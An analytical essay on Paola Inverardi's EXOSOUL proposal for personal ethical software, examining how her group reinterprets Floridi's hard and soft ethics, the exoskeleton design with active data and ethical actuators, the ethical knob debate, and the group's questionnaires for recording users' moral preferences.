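# Hard and soft ethics in Paola Inverardi's proposal for personal ethical software

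## Floridi's distinction and what Inverardi's group makes of it

The philosopher Luciano Floridi introduced the terms hard ethics and soft ethics in 2018, in writings on how societies should govern digital technology. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning that helps make, shape or change the law. Soft ethics concerns what someone who already obeys the law ought to do beyond it.

Paola Inverardi, an Italian software engineer at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in L'Aquila, applied Floridi's distinction to software design. She and her colleagues in EXOSOUL, a project at the University of L'Aquila, set out to design a "software exoskeleton", a personal layer of software that stands between a user and digital systems and acts on the user's moral preferences. They focus mainly on autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that make decisions by themselves or on a user's behalf, such as self-driving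 cars. To design the exoskeleton, they had to say which decisions belong to the system and which to the person. They used Floridi's terms, hard and soft ethics, to draw this line, but changed the meaning of both.

### Ethics before the law and after it

Policy-makers often ask why an organisation that complies with the law should bother with ethics as well. Floridi answers in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018) by comparing society to a game. The players learn from regulation which moves are legal, but not which of the legal moves are good.

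Ethics also applies before any regulation exists, and Floridi calls this hard ethics. His examples include the moral case against apartheid legislation in South Africa and the support for an Icelandic law that makes employers prove they pay women and men equally. People who reason this way are judging the law itself, so they might conclude that they should break it. Floridi uses "ought" for moral duty and "may" for legal permission, and in hard ethics "ought" does not imply "may". Someone can reasonably hold that one ought to do x "even if one may not do x". He calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the Black American woman who broke the law by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger.

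Soft ethics covers the same moral ground as hard ethics, but whoever practises it takes the existing law as settled and asks what one ought to do "over and above the existing regulation, not against it". Here "ought" does imply "may", so soft ethics cannot require an act that the law forbids. This is the Matthew Principle, named after the Gospel verse about rendering to Caesar the things that are Caesar's. In a companion article Floridi loosened it slightly, so that an act needs only the absence of a "may not". This helps because no law expressly authorises most everyday generosity. *The End of an Era* (2021) later gives the example of an employer who pays staff more than the law requires.

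Floridi pictures the space of soft ethics as a trapezoid. The base represents what is feasible, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and it lengthens as technology advances. One side represents compliance with the law and the other respect for human rights. The top is open because there is no limit to the good an agent can do.

The human-rights side is separate from the legal side because some laws are bad, and Floridi warns that soft ethics is then the wrong tool. He thinks it is a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments and companies disregard human rights, and he names China, North Korea and Russia. Even in a country that respects rights, a particular law may call for hard ethics. He cites the Irish abortion referendum of 2018 and the American dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. By 2021 Floridi had reduced the condition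 to a parenthesis: soft ethics assumes a morally acceptable law, and where the law is not acceptable, "then the hard ethics case applies".

Inside the trapezoid, too, there are tests besides legality. Floridi's example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has 99 binding Articles and 173 Recitals, explanatory passages without legal force. Hard ethics, along with politics and economics, helped produce both. Soft ethics helps people interpret them, and Floridi argues that it must cohere with the hard ethics behind them to do this well. Someone who follows the letter of the regulation but works against its purpose would fail this test.

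Floridi counts individuals, groups, companies, governments and other organisations among the agents who can practise soft ethics, but he says little more about individuals. He describes at length "good corporate citizenship", in which a firm spots socially acceptable opportunities early and avoids scandals that would do it serious harm. Stelzer and Veljanova (2019), in *Why do we need both soft (post-compliance) ethics and legal compliance*, read him in a similar way and ask what businesses stand to gain. On this account, a private person who wants her car to act according to her moral principles is a possible agent of soft ethics, though hardly a typical one.

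### How the two terms change

Inverardi's chapter *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, from the early 2020s, stays closest to Floridi's original distinction. She still defines hard ethics as "what makes or shapes the law", but her example is the data protection regulation, which is a law rather than the morality behind one. A few sentences later she expects the producer of a system to guarantee "compliance with the hard ethics rules". Since one can comply with a rule but not with an argument for changing it, the term has already begun to stand for the law itself.

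Later texts from the group complete the change. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023) treats hard ethics as compliance with norms and laws and also with "commonly understood and received ways of behaviour". *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a paper on negotiating robots that Inverardi co-wrote, uses the term for "the ethical rules described by the higher authorities". *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) refers to "non-negotiable constraints imposed by law, regulation, and safety requirements". *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors at L'Aquila, is the plainest. It says that Floridi "defines hard ethics as laws and regulations and soft ethics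 as user ethical preferences", though he defines neither term that way in his 2018 articles.

Others share the engineers' reading, and Floridi is partly responsible for it. Syndicate, a website that hosts discussions of new books, ran a symposium on his *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and its *Symposium Introduction* explains hard ethics as "laws we must obey". Floridi himself wrote there, in reply to a critic, "Hard law, like hard ethics, provides the necessary framework of enforceable rules". That sentence is hard to reconcile with the Rosa Parks Principle, because nobody enforces a duty to break the law.

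The change in soft ethics is easier to miss. Floridi's soft ethics was about what one *ought* to do, while in EXOSOUL's usage it is mostly about what a particular user would like done. Inverardi writes in her chapter that "Personal preferences fall in the scope defined by soft ethics", which places preferences within soft ethics without equating the two. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap she wrote with three colleagues, has the shorter formula "Soft ethics define personal preferences". Alfieri and colleagues had already gone further. For them soft ethics refers to "individual preferences, aspirations, and desires", and they want software to respect a person's preferences "whatever they are".

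The "ought" partly returns in 2026, when Autili and colleagues write that soft ethics governs how systems "ought to behave". They describe several "ethically defensible" behaviours among which people may legitimately differ. A standard of defensibility would exclude some preferences, but they leave the question of how a system could justify its choices by that standard to future research.

### What the changes cost

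Treating the law as a fixed limit on users' preferences clearly rules out conscientious law-breaking. The robots of Reichert and colleagues act on those preferences "unless they violate the law", and Memon and colleagues likewise require compliance with hard ethics and let machines negotiate only over the rest. This is a sensible rule for a commercial product, and it is hard to imagine a producer selling anything else.

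The group's rule has an awkward result in the case that gave Floridi's principle its name. A seat on a segregated bus is a scarce resource with two claimants, the kind of conflict these robots are meant to settle. A personal layer that followed the rule would have given up Parks's seat on her behalf, whatever moral preferences she had recorded, because the law would have decided the matter before her preferences were considered. This example is an inference from the definitions, and neither Floridi nor the group discusses it. Parks could have switched the software off and refused in person, but the more decisions a person delegates, the fewer occasions she has to refuse. The group's definitions leave out Floridi's condition that the law be decent. That condition should therefore accompany the design, at least as a limit on where anyone deploys it.

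Defining "hard ethics" as whatever the user cannot change creates a second difficulty. In her chapter, Inverardi counts serving a queue in order of arrival as part of the system's default *soft* ethics, a producer's choice that applies when the user expresses no preference. Reichert and colleagues list first come, first served among "default built-in rules informed by hard ethics", though no legislature need have passed such a rule. If a programmer's default can be soft in one paper and hard in another, a user has reason to ask who decided which it is. The same worry applies to the "received ways of behaviour" that Alfieri and colleagues treat as hard. A person whose morality departs from custom without breaking any law seems to be just the user who needs a personal layer, yet this definition lets custom override her preferences.

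Treating soft ethics as preference creates a different problem, which appears in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024), a paper Inverardi co-wrote. They quote Floridi's definition of soft ethics in full, including the words "not against it", then model a person's soft ethics as a set of dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. One of their examples is a person who would steal ripe fruit from a private park and who gives the law little weight in that choice. They write that the disposition to be "law defying" can be elicited from these answers. Floridi's definition excludes that disposition from soft ethics, even though it is a fact about the person.

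The hard-ethics rule would presumably stop any software from acting on this entry. But comparing it with the Parks case shows that a profile recording only a willingness to break the law cannot distinguish the fruit thief from the protester, because they differ in their reasons.

A preference is a fact about what someone would choose, whereas a moral reason is a consideration that counts for or against a choice and that other people can examine and dispute. Donati and colleagues compare their method to the behaviourist view in decision theory, on which an agent prefers *x* to *y* if and only if the agent chooses *x* over *y* whenever the opportunity arises. On that view, nobody can act against their own preferences, but people do act against their own morals. For example, a driver might never give way to someone who is ill and be ashamed of it afterwards. If she asked what she ought to do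 over and above the law, she would answer that she ought to give way. But a record of her choices would show that she prefers not to, and software that relied on the record would repeat her failing.

The group has seen part of this problem. Alfieri and colleagues concede that preferences "do not constitute a justification for a behaviour", and they want people to give "articulate reasons" for their choices, a phrase they take from the philosopher Robert Brandom. They also reply, more broadly, that they do not want to be moralistic. People differ in their desires and inclinations, and the group sees no single right way for all of them to act. They "do not wish to impose ethical conduct" on the user.

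This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, and it rests on a moral reason, respect for a person's own choices, which Inverardi's chapter bases on human dignity. That reason supports letting people act on their preferences within limits, but it does not make every lawful preference ethical, and it offers little to the people affected by those preferences. Suppose that a user's car gives way only to drivers of the user's own ethnic group, in a place where no statute covers the matter. The user's preference does not give the other drivers a reason they could accept. Floridi could object on two grounds, human rights and coherence with the morality behind anti-discrimination law. Inverardi could object on the first, since her chapter leaves to individuals only those decisions that "do not break fundamental rights and laws". The later robot papers define hard ethics by laws and authoritative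 rules alone, and it is unclear what in those definitions would rule out the car's behavior.

### Where the law ends

Floridi's critics in the Syndicate symposium raise objections that bear on EXOSOUL, though they do not discuss it. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo points out that Floridi modelled his distinction loosely on that between hard and soft law but then neglected soft law, meaning the guidelines, opinions and recommendations that authorities issue without sanctions. Pagallo adds that compliance comes in degrees. Floridi welcomed the criticism and agreed that hard and soft ethics mirror hard and soft law. The point is more pressing for a robot that must comply first and consult its user second. A health authority's guideline is a rule from a "higher authority", yet the law may leave people free to ignore it, and the group's definitions do not clearly place it under either hard or soft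 ethics.

Alexander Kriebitz and Christoph Lütge object in the same symposium that ethics does not only come after compliance. They argue that it also helps people see what is morally at stake in a technology before they apply the law to it, and helps them choose how to comply. Floridi accepted this too, replying that he had never meant to confine all of ethics to the period after compliance, and that separating hard from soft ethics becomes useful only once laws are in place. Stelzer and Veljanova, who are sympathetic, note that he applies the distinction to data protection only in general terms, without concrete examples.

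More concrete examples might have exposed a problem with turning the distinction into software. Floridi says soft ethics helps to interpret the law where the text is unclear, and he likens this to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges in hard cases rely on principles as well as rules. Whether an act is legal can then depend partly on a judgement of soft ethics. But EXOSOUL needs to settle the legal question first, and then apply the user's preferences to the choices the law leaves open. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* repeats Floridi's remark that hard and soft ethics can be "intertwined inextricably", but still assigns hard ethics to legislation and soft ethics to personal preference.

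That order does little harm when two cars are heading for the same parking space and no law covers the case. But in a grey area, somebody has to decide for the machine where the law stops. Under the division of labour Inverardi describes, the producer decides, though she set out to reduce the producer's power over the user.

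## The argument for a personal software layer

Inverardi wants users, rather than producers, to make the decisions that the law leaves open. She makes her case in *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*. The numbering is added here, but the steps are hers:

1. In a democratic society, the law leaves some decisions to individuals, who make them according to their own ethics.
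2. Autonomous systems are taking over those decisions.
3. Producers can guarantee that a system obeys the law, but not that it respects the values of each person who uses it.
4. Users therefore need software of their own that represents their values to these systems.

Inverardi bases her moral argument on human dignity, which a European advisory group on ethics put at the centre of its 2018 recommendations on autonomous technology. She takes dignity to include people's control over information about themselves and over the decisions machines make on their behalf.

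### Where the steps hold

The law leaves some decisions to individuals, but more than one person may have a claim to the same decision. No statute tells a bakery how to order its queue, so both the baker and the customers are free to decide. In Inverardi's simpler example, a digital system serves a queue like this in order of arrival. A customer wants to give her place to an older woman, but the software doesn't allow it. If the two swap places, nobody else's position changes, so the baker has little reason to object. But if the customer lets the woman in and stays just behind her, everyone who stood between them moves back one place, and they might reasonably want a say.

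The example is weaker evidence that *autonomous* systems are taking over, because a rigid program is enough to block the customer. The two women could have traded paper tickets, but a digital queue may tie each place to a personal identifier. Inverardi complains more broadly that digital systems have made procedures more rigid than the law requires, so people are told that something would be possible "but the system does not allow it". She gives no figures for how often this happens. She also says that a well-designed system could easily manage the exchange. If so, adding a swap button to the queue would solve the problem without personal software.

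Her other example, cookie consent, shows why buttons are sometimes not enough. European law lets people choose which cookies a website may use, but the screens are so slow and complicated that even experts often accept or refuse everything. Personal software makes more sense when there are this many decisions, or when a machine has to make them too quickly to ask the user.

The claim about producers is partly too generous, because EXOSOUL concedes on its website that full adherence to regulation is very difficult or even impossible in practice. But a producer cannot know every user's values. The group's roadmap, *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, adds that the people involved are known only when a system is running, so designers cannot settle the trade-offs between those people's values in advance.

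Even so, a producer could sell a car with ethical settings, and the roadmap lists adjustable systems alongside exoskeletons as a direction for research. Inverardi therefore needs a reason to prefer the user's own software to the producer's settings. Shared and rented cars provide a good one, because passengers who change cars leave their settings behind. Another reason is that the producer decides which choices the settings offer.

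### Two rented cars

Her second example involves two autonomous rental cars, A and B, each with one passenger, heading for the same space at a shopping mall. Under the default ethics set by their producers, each car looks for the free space closest to its passenger's destination, and if two cars are heading for the same space, the closer one takes it. Car A is closer, so it would park and B would drive on, although B's passenger is in poor health.

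With the personal layer, B's passenger has chosen to disclose her condition, so her car can tell A about it. A's passenger is disposed to be generous to people in poor health, so when A receives the message, it leaves the space to B. Inverardi compares the disclosure to a "baby on board" sign, which drivers already use in the hope of some consideration.

Inverardi calls the default utilitarian, which is doubtful. Utilitarians want the best total outcome, and a longer walk is harder on a sick person than on a healthy one, so they would probably give B's passenger the space too once she had disclosed her illness. A producer could program every car to do the same. Compared with that default, the personal layer makes a difference only when A's passenger would refuse, either from selfishness or for a reason no producer could foresee, such as a frightened child waiting at the entrance. The layer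 gives A's passenger the right to decide, but a sick stranger may have to walk further as a result. In slides for a talk in Pisa, Inverardi (2021) asks to whom the default policy seemed fair, and the same question applies to the preferences that replace it.

### Active data and ethical actuators

Autili, Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues (2019) set out the design in *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy*. The exoskeleton blocks or adapts any interaction that would go against the user's preferences. According to the project's website, it could range from a code library a person installs on the machines she uses to an interface she might "wear", eventually on a chip in the body.

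One component protects data. Ordinary data are passive, and anyone who receives a copy can do what they like with it. "Active data" come packaged with software that controls their use, sharing and destruction according to the owner's wishes. Such data can delete themselves after a set time or in response to something the recipient does with them. The researchers call this apoptosis, the biological term for programmed cell death. In the car park, B's message might be readable only by cars competing for the space and disappear once B has parked. The group's short paper *Hey, my data are mine!* (2020) demonstrated the idea on mobile devices. But a machine that has read the message can store its content elsewhere, so deletion protects the passenger only from systems that cooperate.

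The other component, the "ethical actuator", controls actions. It sits between the part of a machine that makes decisions and the parts that carry them out, such as the steering and brakes. When car A decides to enter the space, the actuator intercepts the decision, compares it with the passenger's preferences and stops it. The researchers want to generate these actuators automatically from each user's preferences. But stopping actions can cause a deadlock. If both passengers were ill and generous, each car might wait for the other indefinitely. EXOSOUL lists preventing such deadlocks among its research problems, and the group later turned to automated negotiation.

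All of this requires the producer to build a car that lets outside software intervene. According to EXOSOUL, its users will deal only with systems that accept their requirements, which should break the producers' monopoly. That might work for someone choosing a car, but it is unlikely to work for a patient whose only local hospital uses a system that refuses those requirements. Legislators would have to make such systems accept them, and the exoskeleton would then depend on regulation, even though it was proposed partly because regulation has limits.

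Personal layers also represent only the people who have them. In their 2026 paper on self-adaptive systems, Autili and colleagues describe a drone that monitors the environment and may intrude on the privacy of people who live nearby but do not use it. They want systems to negotiate on behalf of everyone affected, but leave the method to future research.

Autili, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2026) make a proposal that would require less of producers. In *Ethics label for digital systems to promote transparency and user awareness*, they propose a label that explains how a system affects human, societal and environmental values, so that people can choose one that suits their own ethics. The roadmap had already suggested ratings like the energy classes on household appliances. They worry about "ethics washing", in which a company uses a certification mark to look more ethical than it is. They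 tried the label on assistive robots and interviewed experts from universities and industry, but neither the trial nor the interviews can show whether buyers would use it.

The roadmap reports evidence from Apple's app store, which introduced privacy labels in December 2020. A large study found that the labels did little to stop developers collecting sensitive data. In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people beyond the app itself, and the number of apps that collected data for tracking fell significantly. This suggests that giving people control while they use software protects their privacy better than giving them information when they choose it, which favours the exoskeleton over the label. But Apple could impose the rule because it controls the platform, and no maker of personal software has that kind of power over carmakers.

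### Deciding by proxy

Like the systems that worry Inverardi, an exoskeleton makes decisions on its user's behalf. In her 2021 slides, she describes people "becoming autonomous systems" that deal with other systems as equals. This raises the question of whether the user has regained control or only handed it to a different machine.

Delegation need not reduce a person's autonomy. Someone who tells her lawyer to refuse any offer below a certain sum is exercising her own judgement, as long as she chose the sum, can find out what the lawyer did and can change her instructions. Software that met these conditions would give her a say in decisions that would otherwise be left to the producer's default. The group accepts much of this, since Inverardi wants users to be able to override decisions and the roadmap calls for software that recognises when to return control to a person.

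EXOSOUL's plan to infer preferences creates a problem. The roadmap proposes a default profile that the user adjusts and that software then refines by observing her behaviour, perhaps with the help of AI. It warns that a description of who we are, "even a wrong one, becomes operational". If the user never sees what the software has inferred, she cannot correct it, and the exoskeleton decides for her much as the carmaker did. Some company also has to make the exoskeleton, choose which traits it records and decide what it does when the profile does not cover a situation. Inverardi's complaint about producers applies to that company too, although a firm that does not sell the car has less to gain from how the car behaves.

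Suppose the profile is accurate, and A's passenger is asleep when her car gives up the space to the ill person. She is being generous in one sense, because she has agreed to walk further for other people's sake, just as a monthly donation to charity is generous even if the donor has forgotten the date. Donati and colleagues would call her generosity a disposition. But the car is acting on a record of that disposition, and the passenger is unaware of the ill person.

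This matters more because Inverardi's slides describe the passenger's ethics as a virtue ethic. Aristotle held that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing and chooses it for its own sake, and that she becomes generous by practice. The sleeping passenger does not choose this act or get any practice. After years of automatic courtesy, she might be worse at noticing when someone on a train needs her seat.

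The car could ask her, since parking usually leaves a few seconds for a question. Constant questions would become as tiresome as cookie banners, so the software might ask the first few times and act alone only after she tells it to. Each act of kindness would still be only partly hers, but she would clearly have chosen the rule, and that seems enough when only a parking space is at stake.

### Who answers for the decision

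EXOSOUL offers producers an incentive to cooperate. The project argues that if a machine acts on its user's ethics, responsibility can pass to the user and relieve the producer of the "liability burden". Its website cites *The Ethical Knob*, a legal article that examines a similar transfer in detail.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a knob that controls what a self-driving car does in a crash where somebody is bound to die. The altruistic setting makes the car sacrifice its passenger to save other people, the egoistic setting makes it save the passenger at others' expense, and the impartial setting makes it count every life equally and minimise deaths.

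Real crashes involve probabilities, so the paper also describes a continuous version. The passenger's life gets a weight *x* and another person's life gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and chooses the action with the lower result. Suppose that *x* is 0.6, that swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and that staying on course would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would hit the pedestrian, whereas with equal weights it would swerve.

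The legal argument depends on who is in danger. A human driver who kills someone to save her own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious danger they did not create. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, so it is doubtful that the defence covers him. The knob gives the choice back to the passenger, whose own life is at stake, and Contissa and colleagues think the defence may then apply again. It would protect her from criminal punishment, but she might still owe compensation, and they expect insurers to charge more for the egoistic setting. If the passenger is in no danger, her setting has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

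This argument supports EXOSOUL less than the citation suggests. The passenger can answer for the outcome because she foresaw the danger and set the knob herself. A user whose preferences were inferred by software may never have considered the case. Holding her liable would give her the producer's burden without the producer's knowledge of how the system works, which is odd for a project meant to correct an imbalance of power. It would be fairer if users answered for preferences they have set or knowingly confirmed, the exoskeleton's maker for its inferences, and the carmaker for how the car carries out the preferences it is given. Contissa and colleagues already leave manufacturers responsible for making the user's choice possible and ensuring that the car follows it.

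### From crashes to parking spaces

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that nobody should have such a knob. They think personal ethics settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. Bracanović quotes the main steps in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. Some people would at first choose a car that sacrifices them to save a larger number. They would then realise that selfish drivers were taking advantage of them and switch to selfish settings too, and more people would die on the roads. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

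Surveys from 2015 cited by Contissa and colleagues support the premise about selfishness. Most participants wanted other people to have cars that minimise deaths but preferred for themselves a car that protects its passengers. Contissa and colleagues instead conclude that if the state imposed the impartial setting, many people might refuse to use self-driving cars and lose the cars' other safety benefits. Bracanović rejects both personal settings, which he argues would mostly be selfish, and a mandatory setting, which he argues would replace people's moral judgement with an algorithm. He would give cars no rule for choosing between lives.

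EXOSOUL's website cites the knob when it moves from trolley problems, which ask whom to let die, to "more ordinary cases" such as parking. Parking can also produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people often compete for a space. Each time, one of them is ill and the healthy one is closer, and each is ill half the time. Losing the space costs a healthy person 1 unit of inconvenience and an ill person 5. If both are generous when healthy, each loses 0.5 on average. If neither is, each loses 2.5. If only one is generous, that person loses 3 and the selfish one loses nothing. Each therefore does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual generosity to mutual selfishness.

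The pressure to become selfish is much weaker here, however. A person can die because of an altruistic setting in a crash, whereas in a car park she loses a few minutes, which many people already give up for strangers. Generous settings could therefore survive a fair number of free riders. Mandatory and personal ethics can also coexist in a car park. Many countries reserve some bays for disabled people by law and leave the rest to courtesy, and a personal layer could operate within the same arrangement.

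Parking also has a problem that the crash cases lack. A car can try to count the people in its path, but it can't detect that B's passenger is ill unless she discloses it, and a healthy passenger could have her software make the same claim. If false claims became common, generous users would have good reason to change their settings, and people who were ill would lose the most. Cars could require medical proof, but sick passengers would then have to reveal to strangers even more of the information that active data should help them keep private.

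## Questionnaires that try to record a person's soft ethics

An exoskeleton needs a record of its user's moral preferences to act on them. EXOSOUL's researchers call this record an ethical profile. They first tried to build one from personality tests, then from answers to everyday dilemmas, and later worked out how software might apply those answers to new situations. In 2025, Inverardi and two other colleagues tried a role-playing game instead.

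### Two kinds of student

In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) wanted a starting profile that software could give a new user after a short questionnaire and refine later. They recruited 330 students at the University of L'Aquila, with an average age of 20.5, and excluded 13 whose scores were extreme, which left 317.

The students rated how far they agreed with statements from seven scales. Two scales came from ethics position theory, a psychological account of how people's moral judgements differ. One measured idealism, roughly the belief that people should never harm others, and the other measured relativism, the belief that what is right varies with the situation. Four measured the personality traits of honesty-humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people) and narcissism. The last measured normativism, an attachment to external norms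 such as law and order.

The researchers then used a clustering method to sort the students into two groups with similar scores. They called the larger group, with 210 students, "virtuous", because its members scored higher on idealism, honesty-humility and conscientiousness. The 107 "opportunists" scored higher on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. In a separate analysis, they set the number of clusters at four to match the four moral outlooks in ethics position theory. This gave 86 "legalists", 79 "sensible" students, 77 "opportunists" and 75 "virtuous" ones.

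The silhouette value measures how distinct such clusters are. For each person, it is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is the average distance to the other members of her cluster and *b* is the average distance to members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that she clearly belongs to her cluster, and one near 0 that she is on the border. The average was 0.3 for two clusters and 0.20 for four. At 0.3, a student's average distance to members of her own cluster is only 30% smaller than to members of the other. The researchers call both values acceptable, but by a common rule of thumb 0.3 indicates weak structure and 0.20 no substantial structure.

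They also report that a second statistical method assigned 98.1% of the students to the correct cluster. This is weak evidence that the two types exist, because the second method used the same scores that had defined the clusters, and the clustering method would have divided any set of scores in two.

The students also rated how often they did certain things online, from "never" to "always". The questions covered violating other people's privacy (for example, using a friend's photo without permission), infringing copyright, and caution, such as reading a website's privacy policy. The opportunists reported more violations and infringements and less caution. These differences are too large to be chance, but a student's cluster does little to predict that student's answers. A calculation from the published statistics shows that the cluster explains about 8% of the variation in privacy violations,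 9% in copyright infringement and 2% in caution. If one student were picked at random from each cluster, the opportunist would report more privacy violations than the other student only about two times in three.

Even that may be too favourable, because the students reported their own behaviour in the same sitting. A student who wanted to look good could have overstated her honesty and understated her piracy, and her answers would match regardless of what she really did. The behaviours were also a poor test of soft ethics. Using unlicensed software is usually illegal, so the group would count it under hard ethics, and reading a privacy policy is mostly a matter of prudence.

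### Thirteen dilemmas and four reasons

A year later, Alfieri, Donatella Donati, Simone Gozzano, Lorenzo Greco and Marco Segala abandoned this approach in a paper that Inverardi did not co-write. They blamed the "poor predictive powers" of the first questionnaire. They concluded that knowing that someone is idealistic or Machiavellian is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing what she would do in a particular situation. They also thought that labelling people this way meant judging them.

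They wrote thirteen short scenarios instead. In one, the respondent is leaving a post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down, and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand. Does she stop and help? After answering yes or no, she rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four reasons weighed on her choice:

- the consequences for others
- the consequences for herself
- her personal experiences
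- respect for the law

The researchers wrote some scenarios to challenge a particular reason. They contrast their method with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare but did not explain their choices. Asking for reasons can show when people make the same choice for different reasons.

Of the 122 people who took part, 88 completed the questionnaire. In each of the five scenarios for which the paper gives figures, between 80% and 94% of respondents gave the same answer. For example, 94% would not secretly raise their exam grades, and 89% would not donate when Wikipedia asked for money. In such cases, a producer's default would suit most people, so a personal profile would mainly help the minority who answered differently.

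The ratings were less distinctive. In one scenario, the respondent finds ripe fruit in a private park with an open gate and nobody around. Of the 88 respondents, 76 (86%) would not steal any. As the researchers expected, respect for the law had the highest average rating among these 76, at 4.04, but personal experiences was almost as high, at 4.01. Consequences for oneself averaged 3.76 and consequences for others 3.42.

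Another scenario asks whether respondents would tell someone they know about a lie that damages that person's reputation. Fourteen people (16%) would not. The paper says their main reason was the consequences for themselves, which averaged 4.36, but its table gives personal experiences a slightly higher average, 4.43. The answers did reflect the difference between a legal question and a private one, since respect for the law averaged only 1.71 among these fourteen.

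The reason "personal experiences" averaged above 4 in every case the paper reports. The researchers admit that it is therefore "not very informative". This is unsurprising, since almost any choice owes something to experience. The researchers planned to replace it with satisfaction with one's choice and concern for how the choice looks to other people. The group's models from 2024 and 2026 still use personal experiences.

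Poor prediction was the main reason for the new design, but this first round tested only whether the scenarios brought out the intended reasons, not whether the answers predicted anything. According to the paper, a survey as large as the first was already under way, but its results do not seem to have appeared by late 2026. *Ethics and Privacy in the Age of AI* (Alfieri, 2025), a doctoral thesis with Inverardi as tutor, covers both questionnaires, but its abstract mentions no larger survey.

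### Which answers count

In 2024, Donati and colleagues, with Inverardi again a co-author, worked out how software might turn the answers into dispositions. The software must first check whether a person's answer fits their reasons. The paper illustrates this with four people in the post office scenario, which emphasizes consequences for others.

| Respondent | Helps the clerk? | Weight of consequences for others | Do answer and reason fit? |
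|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| b | No | 1 | Yes |
| c | Yes | 1 | No |
| d | No | 4 | No |

The software can infer one disposition from a's answer and another from b's, but it discards the answers of c and d. Donati and colleagues assign this decision to a function they call an oracle, which they assume exists but have not built. To build it, they would need software that can determine from an ordinary description whether "yes" is the considerate answer, as in the post office, or the inconsiderate one, as in the park.

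The discarded respondents may have good reasons for their answers. Perhaps c once worked behind a counter and helps out of fellow feeling, so she gives her high rating to personal experiences. Perhaps d is hurrying to collect a child from school, so she gives great weight to consequences for others, but is thinking of the child rather than anyone in the queue. Respondents can say on the form how much consequences mattered, but not who would bear them. The form also has no clear place for a promise or a religious duty. The oracle could therefore discard people whose reasons are consistent but unusual, and a standard profile is least likely to suit them.

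Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, replace the oracle with a calculation. Whoever writes a scenario also rates each possible action on the four reasons, one of which is now compliance with social norms instead of respect for the law. To compare these ratings with the respondent's, the software takes the smaller of the two ratings for each reason, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger ratings, so identical ratings score 1.

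In their example, the writer rates taking the fruit at 1 for others, 4 for oneself, 1 for social norms and 3 for personal experience. A respondent who would take it gives ratings of 1, 5, 1 and 5. The score is (1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12, or 0.75. This is above the example's threshold of 0.7, so the software keeps the answer.

This is easy to program, but it can discard a sincere answer and keep a careless one. The writer rates leaving the fruit alone at 5, 2, 5 and 4. Suppose one respondent leaves it only because social norms forbid taking it, and gives 1, 1, 5 and 1. The software discards her answer because she scores 8/16, or 0.5. It keeps the answer of another respondent who leaves the fruit and ticks 5 for everything without reading the questions, since he scores 16/20, or 0.8. A lower threshold would admit the first respondent, but also more careless answers.

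The calculation also gives the scenario's writer a good deal of power, because the writer's ratings become the kind of predetermined moral model that the 2023 questionnaire was meant to avoid. The 2026 article allows different designers to use different ratings. But if a user's reasons differ too much from the designer's, her profile would still record nothing about her.

### From one dilemma to another

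No questionnaire can cover every situation, so the software has to generalise. In the 2024 model, a scenario can involve any combination of the four reasons, including none, which makes 2⁴ = 16 categories. The software applies a preference inferred from one scenario to every other scenario in the same category. If a respondent helps the clerk, for example, the software predicts that she will act for other people's benefit in every scenario that involves only that reason.

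The 2023 figures give grounds for doubt. The researchers wrote the Wikipedia scenario to test how respondents weigh consequences for themselves, and they discuss the lie as if it tested the same thing. Saying yes in either case could leave the respondent worse off, so a person who puts herself first should say no to both. But 78 of the 88 respondents would not donate and 74 would tell the person about the lie, so at least 64 (78 + 74 − 88) said no to the first and yes to the second. The oracle might discard some of these answers, and the lie may also involve other reasons. Still, the most likely explanation is that people care more about an acquaintance's reputation than about Wikipedia's budget, and the categories do not record who is affected or how much is at stake.

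The 2026 model is more fine-grained, describing each situation by a list of features, such as "private property" or "no one observing". Software can then look for similar situations in which the user has already made a choice. In one example, an assistant gives up its user's place in a queue to a person in a wheelchair because the user made a similar choice before. The model does not specify how similar two situations must be. When no recorded disposition matches exactly, the options mentioned include doing nothing and choosing at random. Doing nothing seems better, because a random choice would not express anybody's ethics.

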